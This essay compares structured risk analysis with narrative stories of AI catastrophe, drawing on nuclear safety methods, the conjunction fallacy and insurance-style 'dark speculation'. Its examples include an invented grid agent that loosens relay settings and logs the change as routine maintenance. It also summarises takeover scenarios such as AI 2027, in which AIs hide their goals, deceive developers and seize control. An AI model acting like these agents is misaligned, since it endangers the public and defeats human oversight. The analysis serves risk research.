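# Structured risk analysis and narrative scenarios for AI catastrophe

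## What are the two ways of describing an AI catastrophe?

Structured risk analysis and narrative scenarios are two ways of describing how advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm to very large numbers of people. A narrative scenario describes a sequence of events in free prose, and its writer decides what to include and in how much detail. An analyst using a structured method fills in the same fields, or answers the same questions, for every risk. Engineers developed structured methods for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and researchers now apply them to AI.

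### One accident, told twice

An invented accident makes the difference easier to see. Here it is as a story:

> In the second week of a heatwave, an AI agent was running the region's power grid with one standing instruction, to avoid interruptions. Protective relays, which cut off a line before it burns out, were tripping several times a day. The agent calculated that most of the trips would stop if the relays allowed more current, so it loosened the settings at forty substations overnight and filed the change as routine maintenance. The engineer on the night shift, working alone, had already approved eleven such notices and approved this one too. At four the next afternoon a line sagged into a tree and no relay cut it off. The fault spread through the network, transformers burned, and the city lost power in 39-degree heat. By the third day the hospitals were turning people away.

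And here is the same accident as a record, again with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | AI agent with permission to change relay settings |
| Cause | Agent's instructions cover interruptions but not equipment limits |
| Steps | Agent loosens settings at many substations; engineer approves; a line fault occurs and relays fail to isolate it; fault spreads and destroys transformers |
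| Safeguards | Human approval (weak: engineer sees a one-line summary); monthly audit of settings (too slow); spare transformers (enough for a third of losses) |
| Outcome | Blackout of a large city for three days or more in extreme heat |
| Period | One year of operation by one grid company |
| Likelihood | 1 in 2,000 |
| Severity | About 900 deaths |

The record has no room for the eleven earlier notices or the engineer working alone. Those details explain why a sensible person would approve a dangerous change with little scrutiny, and anyone redesigning the approval screen would learn more from them than from the word "weak". A reader of the story cannot tell whether to expect such an accident once a decade or once in a million years, and does not learn how many people die or that the company audits its settings every month. The record looks more exact, but it doesn't show where the 1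 in 2,000 came from.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

The usual account of what a complete description needs comes from two consultants who worked on nuclear risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is really asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer is a triplet (s, p, x), in which s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the whole list of such answers:

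R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to measuring risk by multiplying probability by consequence. A 1-in-10 chance of ten deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of ten thousand deaths both come to one expected death, but few people would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the list of scenarios and draw it as a curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst. Suppose the grid company lists three scenarios for the coming year: ten deaths with probability 0.01, a hundred deaths with probability 0.002, and the nine hundred deaths of the blackout with probability 0.0005. The chance of at least nine hundred deaths is then 0.0005, of at least a hundred 0.0025, and of at least ten 0.0125. If a second grid company's curve crosses this one, neither company is riskier at every level of damage.

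The s in the triplet stands for a category of events. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, and the categories must not overlap, or the same event is counted twice. In a story, a line might sag into a tree at four in the afternoon, after exactly eleven approvals. The chance of that exact sequence is practically nil, which is no measure of the danger. A probability is useful only once someone has decided which wider class of events the story represents, and writers rarely specify that class.

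Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" to mean a degree of confidence given the evidence, and "frequency" to mean a count of repeated events. An analyst can therefore give a probability to something that has never happened. Risk, under this definition, also depends on what the observer knows. They gave the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have sworn that reaching into his mailbox was safe, though there was a rattlesnake in it.

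No list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered this criticism by adding a line, "other", for the scenarios nobody has thought of, and proposed estimating its probability from the fact that no such event has happened yet. This probably doesn't help much with AI. If some unlisted kind of accident occurs on average once in a hundred years, at a constant rate, the probability of ten years without one is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. Ten years without such an accident are therefore almost no evidence against the risk, and the AI systems of ten years ago were also very different from today's.

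The blackout story is typical in that it supplies two parts of the triplet, a scenario and a vague consequence, but no likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field built around a workshop with 22 experts, found that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios or comparing their importance. This makes the work hard to use for deciding which safeguard to fund first.

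### Hazard, harm, scenario and threat model

The vocabulary is also a problem. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recalled that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that each author give their own definition.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the international vocabulary, defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm". Harm is the damage that actually results. Kaplan and Garrick's example of a hazard is the ocean, which is the same for everyone. The risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on a liner, because the liner is a safeguard.

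People who write about AI often call the hazard itself the risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticizes published attempts to estimate AI risk for this, since they mostly measure what a model can do. A test result showing that a model can help someone design a pathogen measures a hazard, but it doesn't show who would use the model, what else they would need, or who would stop them. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the outcome usually depends more on how vulnerable people are than on the hazard, so the same grid failure would kill far fewer people on a mild day in October.

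A scenario is a sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. Touzet and colleagues call laying out those steps "scenario building" and assigning a likelihood and a severity "risk estimation". They hold that a risk model needs both, because estimates alone leave out much of what matters and people can't settle a trade-off using only scenarios.

"Threat model" is the least consistently used of these terms. Touzet and colleagues use it only for cases in which an adversary, such as a criminal or a terrorist group, means to do harm. Other AI researchers use it for almost any account of how AI could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues, for instance, apply it both to misuse and to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The grid agent intends no harm, so its accident is a scenario under either definition but a threat model only under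 the broad one.

### Identifying, analysing and evaluating

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general international standard, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. The division matters because people often compare methods that do different jobs.

Identification means finding, recognising and describing risks. At the grid company it is the meeting at which somebody points out that the agent can change the relay settings. Several structured methods mainly serve this stage:

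- a hazard identification study, in which a group lists hazards, causes, consequences and safeguards on a worksheet;
- failure mode and effects analysis, a table of the ways each part or step can fail;
- system-theoretic process analysis, a search for unsafe commands and missing feedback.

Analysis means working out how the accident would unfold and how large the risk is, given the existing safeguards. For example, analysts might ask how often engineers approve a change they have not read, or how fast a fault spreads when the relays do not respond to it. A fault tree, which traces an unwanted outcome back to its causes, helps them work out how the accident would unfold. Probabilistic risk assessment, which gives each step a probability, helps them estimate the risk.

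Evaluation means comparing the result with criteria the organisation has set, to decide whether to act. If the grid company tolerates at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a blackout that kills hundreds, a 1-in-2,000 chance is five times the limit. People often make this comparison with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity categories.

Kaplan and Garrick would have disliked that last step, because they thought a risk could be acceptable only as part of an option that also has costs and benefits. If a one-day delay on relay changes would remove most of the danger for almost no money, the company should not accept a risk of 1 in 2,000, or even 1 in 20,000.

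A story can identify a risk well. Problems arise when readers skip the analysis and go straight from identification to evaluation, judging a risk intolerable because the story is vivid or negligible because it is strange.

European rules for AI companies follow much the same order. Companies that sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to identifying a model's large-scale risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them if they are not. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake produced the code's safety chapter. Companies write their scenarios at the identification stage. The code requires only that the number and level of detail of the scenarios be "appropriate", so presumably one company could write a few paragraphs and another a long worksheet. The code requires "state of the art" methods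 for the later modelling of each risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them and that there is no consensus on what they are.

### Where the two traditions come from

The nuclear industry used something like a story before it adopted structured methods. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory described a reactor that suddenly loses its coolant while the emergency cooling and the containment both fail. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the US Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts for the likelihood, which they put at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Opponents of nuclear power cited the estimate of 3,400 deaths to good effect.

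Early attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident went badly. In the mid-1960s one contractor, working from very little operating data, concluded that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors could have up to two a year. A second estimate, based partly on data and partly on judgment, ranged from one in a hundred million to one in ten million billion. Regulatory staff judged the estimates useless.

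In 1972 the commission turned to Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team, which grew to nearly 60 experts, used fault trees, a technique that Bell Labs had devised in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. The team combined these with event trees, which run in the opposite direction, starting from a mishap such as a burst pipe and branching forward according to whether each safeguard works or fails. Jackson and colleagues describe the resulting Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale application of both techniques. Engineers in aerospace and the chemical industry developed the methods further and brought them into regulation.

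The study's numbers soon drew heavy criticism, but its findings are still instructive. Rasmussen had expected to confirm the one-in-a-million figure, but the team arrived at about one in 17,000. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disable several safeguards at once, rather than from the dramatic rupture people had been picturing since 1957. In 1979 a small leak and operator error led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

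Writing about AI catastrophe has other roots, which Jackson and colleagues trace to a philosophical and technical literature arguing that sufficiently capable AI would differ in kind from earlier technologies and could do irreversible harm. Much of the discussion then took place on online forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Cooke complains that these communities think about risk in their own way and overlook disaster research and safety science. The complaint has some merit, but engineers' tools were never easy to apply to AI. Classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance. Developers train current AI systems on data and, as Touzet and colleagues stress, have no complete blueprint of how the systems work inside. Prose was the obvious choice for writers who had neither a list of components to analyze nor past AI catastrophes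 to count.

The case for using the engineers' methods anyway rests largely on comparison. According to the ISO standard, a structured approach "contributes to consistent and comparable results". Kaplan and Garrick went further and claimed that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. Their claim describes ideal reasoners, whereas real analysts never have identical evidence or start from the same list of scenarios. If it holds even roughly in practice, a company or a government could compare the blackout record with another team's record of an AI-assisted pandemic and decide which to work on first. Otherwise, the two records have little in common beyond their layout, and the analysts have given up story details such as the eleven notices and the tired engineer for a number that nobody can defend. The question is whether structure makes AI risks comparable,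 and how much of the stories' content it leaves out.

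## Why do researchers write AI catastrophes as stories?

Much of the best-known writing on AI catastrophe consists of stories that researchers posted online for one another. Many appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose index *AI Risk Concrete Stories* says authors often use them to make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable". A companion index, *Threat Models (AI)*, credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with a stricter standard. Ideally, an author explains how developers arrive at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and how AGI then leads to catastrophe, but few stories do both equally well.

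### The main stories

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote *What failure looks like* (2019) to replace the stereotype of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. In its first part, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue whatever people can measure, such as profit or reported crime. The measures drift away from what people wanted, and people gradually lose the ability to change course. In the second part, some systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well only while people can still correct them. During a crisis such as a war or a cyberattack, so many of them fail at once that people cannot recover.

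Christiano named no company and gave no dates. He wanted a business-as-usual version so that readers could separate doubts about the risk itself from doubts about aggravating factors such as very fast progress. He also warned that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". His argument depends on the two mechanisms, so it would still hold if every event in the plot turned out differently.

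In June 2021 AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, held a workshop on "vignettes". Participants wrote their own plausible histories of the future, criticised the implausible parts of each other's drafts and revised them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who announced the workshop, wrote a year-by-year account of AI for it called "What 2026 Looks Like". He got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT he anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the publication date might take the account for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander was hardly neutral, since he was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, but anyone can check the predictions.

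Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" appeared in February 2025. In the story, an AI company's newest model improves very quickly, hides that its goals differ from its developers', and gains control of the company's computers. Most people then die in a war and an outbreak of engineered organisms. Clymer presented the story as a nightmare he found plausible and said it was not a prediction.

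*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the sequel to Kokotajlo's vignette and is meant as a prediction. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding and then its research, and finds signs that its newest AI is deceiving it. In the "race" ending, the company and the US government continue because they fear China, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, they slow down and rebuild the system so that they can monitor it, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

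### How the AI 2027 team worked

The authors drew on forecasts of computing power and AI abilities, and published supporting research alongside the story. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems and respond to one another's moves. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. More than 100 people commented on drafts, and Alexander rewrote the result in a livelier style.

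They started with no particular ending in mind and wrote the race ending first. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. Both endings could follow from those premises, which suggests that the earlier chapters do little to determine the outcome.

The introduction describes the scenario as one of many possible futures and compares writing it to predicting the course of a third world war. It gives no probability for the story as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland said in their announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum that they were "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

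The year in the title, 2027, was the authors' single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. For example, someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come later.

### How the dates have moved

Critics concentrated on the forecast of when AI would outperform human programmers. One of its methods extrapolated the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI completes about half the time. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that 4.05, and the whole endless series adds up to

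5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

On that curve the time horizon becomes infinite in just over four years, whether AI starts from one-hour tasks or one-second tasks. In June 2025, a critic who writes as titotal pointed out that the model's output therefore depended very little on what AI could already do.

The authors have since conceded much of this. In their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they wrote that it is unclear which time horizon, if any finite one, would amount to full automation of coding. They now give most weight to estimates of how much AI already speeds up programmers at AI companies. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the original timeline forecast, had disagreed about the dates from the start. It expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

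At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was late 2029. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the pace the story predicted, and by August the team's estimate was 70–90%. The story's political predictions were less accurate. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The team considers public attention to AI its biggest error, though it also doubts the survey it used to measure that attention.

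In their latest statement, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

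The main reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic. The authors infer from it that AI is already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of the story on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. A model that was so far off in August is a shaky guide to 2027, although it erred by underestimating the speed-up.

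In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They meant an explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Christiano's 2019 story described a gradual decline, but according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

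The grading mostly tests the first half of Shah's standard, the account of how developers get to AGI. Being roughly right about computing power and coding is impressive, but it is weak evidence about whether AIs would turn against people or whether people would stop them.

### What an author gains from writing a story

An author who writes a story in which an AI takes control of a company has to decide who notices, a question that may never come up in an abstract argument. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that writing out the whole picture made them notice connections they had missed and sometimes changed how likely a possibility seemed. The vignettes workshop relied on the same effect, with other participants asking the awkward questions.

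Stories can also show how people react to a danger and what happens as a result. The obvious objection to Christiano's first part is that governments would see the problem and regulate. A table of safeguards might give regulation one line and a rating, but Christiano has to describe what follows. Some states do restrict AI, and they fall behind economically and militarily. In the second part, people are so good at stamping out small failures that they may never have the medium-sized accident that would have alarmed them into acting. A safeguard that works one year can therefore make the next year more dangerous, which is hard to record in a form that rates each safeguard separately.

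A story with specific dates can also embarrass its writers if events prove it wrong. The AI 2027 team could grade their work only because it contained many specific claims, and critics could use the same claims against them. Stories also attract readers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended AI 2027 for drawing attention to important questions, and the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. It is hard to tell how much the story contributed to his invitation.

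### The objection that catastrophe is merely conceivable

Dubber and Lazar (2025) object that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in vague and a priori terms. They argue that these researchers try to show that a catastrophe is conceivable but give little guidance to anyone who has to act. A reader may even conclude that there is time to wait for clearer signs.

A common reply is that you can be sure of losing to Magnus Carlsen at chess without knowing which moves will beat you. But this analogy persuades only people who already accept that AI would be far more capable than us and would act against us. It also doesn't help a government choose which safeguard to pay for.

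The objection applies to some of these stories more than others. AI 2027 is hardly vague, since it gives dates and quantities, but it devotes far more work to how AI becomes superhuman than to how it kills everyone. Clymer's story has a similar balance. Christiano's describes a mechanism, but he says there may be no point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, so the story does little to help readers tell whether the process has begun. All three lack an estimate of how likely the disaster is from someone other than the author.

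### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to supply that estimate. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has studied drug regulation, and the paper starts by contrasting AI with medicines. A regulator worried that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, and lacks only the probability. With advanced AI, there is no list of the things that could go wrong, and an event has to be described before anyone can assign it a probability.

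Past experience is a poor source for the list. Carpenter and his co-authors borrow the term "Lucretius problem" from the writer Nassim Taleb for people's tendency to assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen. The paper sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those known to God alone. Kaplan and Garrick put this last group on a line marked "other". Dark speculation is a procedure for moving items off that line:

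1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how probable it is over a given period and how large the losses would be.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for catastrophes that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a total for the known risks.
5. It publishes the story and the revised estimates.
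6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats from step 2.

The story has to specify who acts, what they do and how the events are linked. To be useful for prevention, it also needs at least one point where a different action would have averted the loss, such as the engineer's approval in the blackout story.

The mathematical model comes from insurance. In its simplest form, the total loss up to time t is

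X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random, at a constant average rate λ. If the average loss is ξ, the expected loss per year is λξ. Now take an analyst who commissions no stories, and who would think of catastrophe k unaided with probability πₖ. Compared with the agency's total, this analyst's estimate is on average too low by

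Σ (1 − πₖ) λₖ ξₖ

The blackout had a yearly probability of 1 in 2,000 and killed 900 people, which gives 0.45 expected deaths a year. If the analyst had an 80% chance of overlooking it, the estimate falls short by an average of 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.36 deaths a year, and every other overlooked scenario adds to the shortfall. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. Calculating that variation involves squaring the size of each loss, so leaving out rare and enormous catastrophes distorts it most.

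The paper concludes from this that speculation helps most in the early rounds and where unaided analysts are slow to learn. It recommends running another round as long as the expected improvement outweighs the effort of writing the story and estimating its losses. A more detailed story takes more work, but the paper assumes that it makes the loss estimates less noisy.

The writers and the underwriters should work independently, so that the underwriters can give even a terrifying story a tiny probability. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, one inflated estimate can push the total estimated risk past the level at which a regulator would ban the technology. An analyst who had never heard the story would then have estimated the risk more accurately.

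The central result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model measures the unaided analyst's error against the agency's own estimate, and it assumes that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero. If underwriters consistently misjudge AI, further rounds will repeat the mistake. The paper states other limits. Real catastrophes may come in clusters or set one another off. A misaligned AI might read the published stories and choose a harm that nobody had listed, so the agency may need to keep some stories secret.

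The paper reports no trial of the method on AI. The closest example is a US Treasury exercise. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government copy it for AI. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers what they would lose. One scenario described a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the hour and the wind. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider.

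The Treasury has run this exercise 11 times. Since 2017 all but the smallest insurers have had to take part, and at least 90% respond. One modelled attack, on nuclear power plants, caused total losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme, including this exercise, costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

This is decent evidence that insurers can estimate the losses from an event that has never happened, once somebody has described it precisely. They could not have done so for "a terrorist attack" in general, which is the best argument for basing structured analysis on a story. But none of the imagined attacks has taken place, so nobody knows how accurate the estimates are. The Treasury also asks mainly about losses, whereas dark speculation needs a probability too. To estimate that probability, underwriters would first have to agree on which wider class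 of attacks such a specific story represents.

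## Why are two such stories hard to compare?

Suppose a government has the money to guard against only one of two AI catastrophes. In the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, people gradually lose the ability to change course. In the race ending of AI 2027, AIs kill almost everyone. To rank them, an official would need to know each story's end state, period, starting assumptions, level of detail, safeguards in place and likelihood, and how much the stories differ on each.

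| Field | *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AI 2027, race ending |
|---|---|---|
| End state | People lose most of their influence over the future but may survive | AIs kill almost everyone |
| Period | *Left blank* | 2025 to 2030 |
| Starting assumptions | Gradual progress; companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems that pursue whatever people can measure | AI automates coding and then AI research; the US and China race each other |
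| Level of detail | A mechanism, with no named company | Events in order, with dates and quantities |
| Safeguards | Some states restrict AI and fall behind; *how strictly is left blank* | The company finds signs of deception and continues anyway |
| Likelihood | *Left blank* | *Left blank for the story as a whole* |

Christiano had reasons for leaving out dates, but without them the official can't tell whether the two dangers belong to the same decade.

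The end states also differ in kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which some people might survive. It treats permanent disempowerment as a third outcome, in which people lose any meaningful influence over the future but may stay alive and even prosper. Each outcome needs its own argument. A story of extinction has to explain why nobody survives, even though people live all over the world in very different conditions. AI 2027 attempts this by having the AI release a dozen biological weapons in major cities and drones then kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Christiano has to explain why people could never take their authority back. Whether comfortable powerlessness is nearly as bad as extinction is a question of values that more detailed stories cannot settle.

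Safeguards matter because an author can make almost any AI look dangerous by surrounding it with careless people. In AI 2027's other ending, the same company slows down and the mass killing never happens. Some of the difference between two stories may therefore reflect a disagreement about how companies behave under pressure rather than about AI.

### More detail, less probability

The level of detail causes the most trouble, because it changes the likelihood. A story is one path through many possible events. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each judged on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened:

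P(story) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Imagine two authors who agree about everything and think each step is 90% likely given the steps before it. One author writes a story with ten steps, so its probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The other adds ten more steps, and the probability falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An official comparing these figures would conclude that the first author is much more worried, but the figures differ only because the second story has more steps.

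Adding detail to a story lowers its probability only when the detail rules out other possibilities, as a date, a country or a weapon does. AI 2027 has many such details. Splitting a step into smaller ones doesn't lower the probability. If an author describes one 90% step as two smaller ones, each should be about 95% likely, and the product is still about 90%.

A low probability for one story also doesn't mean that the overall risk from AI is low. If ten stories each have a 2% chance, and no two can both happen, there is a 20% chance that one of them will happen.

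Authors can reasonably reply that they meant a story to stand for a class of futures, not to predict an exact path. The class can be quite probable even if the story is not.

That seems right, but authors rarely state the limits of the class. Would AI 2027 still be correct if the leading company were Chinese, if the AIs left a few million people alive, or if everything happened in 2036? Suppose only five of the twenty steps are essential, and each is 90% likely given the essential steps before it. The class then has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Two readers who agree about every step could report 12% and 59% for the same story because they disagree about what counts as it coming true. Jackson and colleagues observe that authors usually leave such uncertainty implicit in the narrative, so a reader is unlikely to notice the disagreement.

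### Why detail is persuasive

People often judge a story more probable as details are added, when they should judge it less probable. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in that year. Both used a nine-point scale running from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

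Any future with both an invasion and a suspension includes a suspension, so the two together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. Yet the forecasters gave the two together an average probability of 0.47%, and the suspension alone 0.14%. These averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. Judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

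Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found the same pattern among 245 students. The students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a California earthquake that causes such a flood.

As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each forecaster saw only one description, so the higher estimate can't be explained by people comparing the two and taking "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". A better defence of the forecasters is that the mention of Poland reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked, in which case the higher estimate might have been the more sensible one. Tversky and Kahneman preferred another explanation, that people find it easier to judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion than to judge the chance of both, and the first judgement raises their estimate of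 the second.

Under either explanation, people give a higher estimate to the version with a plausible cause, so a gap between the estimates for two AI stories may reflect how fully each author explained the disaster. But the experiment used scenarios only a sentence long, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be for something as long as AI 2027.

The error also depends on how the question is worded. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities, and Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, considers this criticism partly justified. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support it. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible.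 When students were asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made the mistake. It is harder to ask about AI catastrophe this way because there is only one future, not a set of cases to count.

Another of their remedies may be more practical. When students first had to estimate what share of the men were over 55, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%. In dark speculation, Carpenter and colleagues keep the underwriters apart from the writers, but the underwriters still read the detailed story, much as the second group in Istanbul read about Poland. The underwriters could apply this remedy by first estimating the chance of the outcome alone, such as a three-day blackout of a large city, and then the chance of each main step.

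Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way to judge its probability.

### Sorting the stories by type

Several researchers have tried to make the stories comparable by describing them all in the same terms. In 2021 Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin put seven prominent stories of AI takeover into a table, because they had been confused about how the stories related to one another. They used three variables:

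- whether AI abilities jump suddenly or grow gradually;
- whether one system takes over or many do;
- what is wrong with the systems' goals.

They distinguished two kinds of failure for the last of these. In outer misalignment, developers train a system towards the wrong goal and it learns that goal. In inner misalignment, the system learns some other goal during training. They classified both parts of Christiano's essay as gradual takeovers by many systems, but part 1 involves outer misalignment and part 2 involves inner misalignment.

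Three of the seven stories, including Christiano's part 1, match on all three variables. Clarke and Martin could distinguish them only by how far the AIs' goals depart from what people want. This difference affects the ending. Clarke and Martin thought there was perhaps an even chance that the AIs in part 1 would leave some people alone, and a much lower chance in the other two stories.

A second table, listing the assumptions behind each story, was more useful. If AI improves suddenly, nobody has time to respond, so the author doesn't have to explain what governments do. An author who assumes gradual progress has to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems for years, possibly after a series of accidents. The official can therefore compare the stories without numbers, by asking whether a sudden leap in ability or years of bad decisions is easier to believe.

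Clarke and Martin had to decide for themselves where each story belonged, and they warned that they might have misread other people's work. They did not score the stories for likelihood or severity. They also quoted Christiano's comment that, in another of his stories, the technical problem is somewhat harder than he expects and society handles AI more competently than he expects. A story need not describe the future its author thinks most likely, which is another reason to be careful about treating it as a forecast.

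Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven dimensions and applies them to six broad kinds of risk:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does somebody mean to cause harm? |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? |
| Entity | Does the risk come from people, AI or both? |
| Polarity | Does one agent cause the harm, or do several interact? |
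| Linearity | Is there a direct chain of causes, or are there feedback loops? |
| Reach | Does the harm stay with those involved, or spill over to others? |
| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of one? |

This makes some differences easy to see. Chin describes sudden loss of control as a single AI acting through a direct chain of causes, and gradual loss of control as many agents interacting with feedback loops. The answers also help identify safeguards. For example, checking customers' identities helps only against people who intend harm, while risks with feedback loops call for methods that examine a whole system.

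Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective, and the ratings are also debatable. Chin rates the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, although most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with it. Chin rates gradual loss of control "variable" for competency and order in the discussion, but "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Two authors rating the same risk could therefore easily disagree. Chin also traces only one path for each kind of risk and assigns no probabilities or severities.

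A newer scheme, from *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), describes different classes of scenario in different terms. It defines six axes but uses only three for each class. Loss of control varies by how concentrated access to the AI is, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Dangerous concentrations of power vary by intent, whether the actor has the authority to use the AI in this way, and whether a human approves the AI's actions. Fitting the axes to each class probably helps planners cover a good range of cases within it. But these two classes share no axis, so planners can't use the scheme to compare a loss of control with a seizure of power.

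### Scoring likelihood and severity

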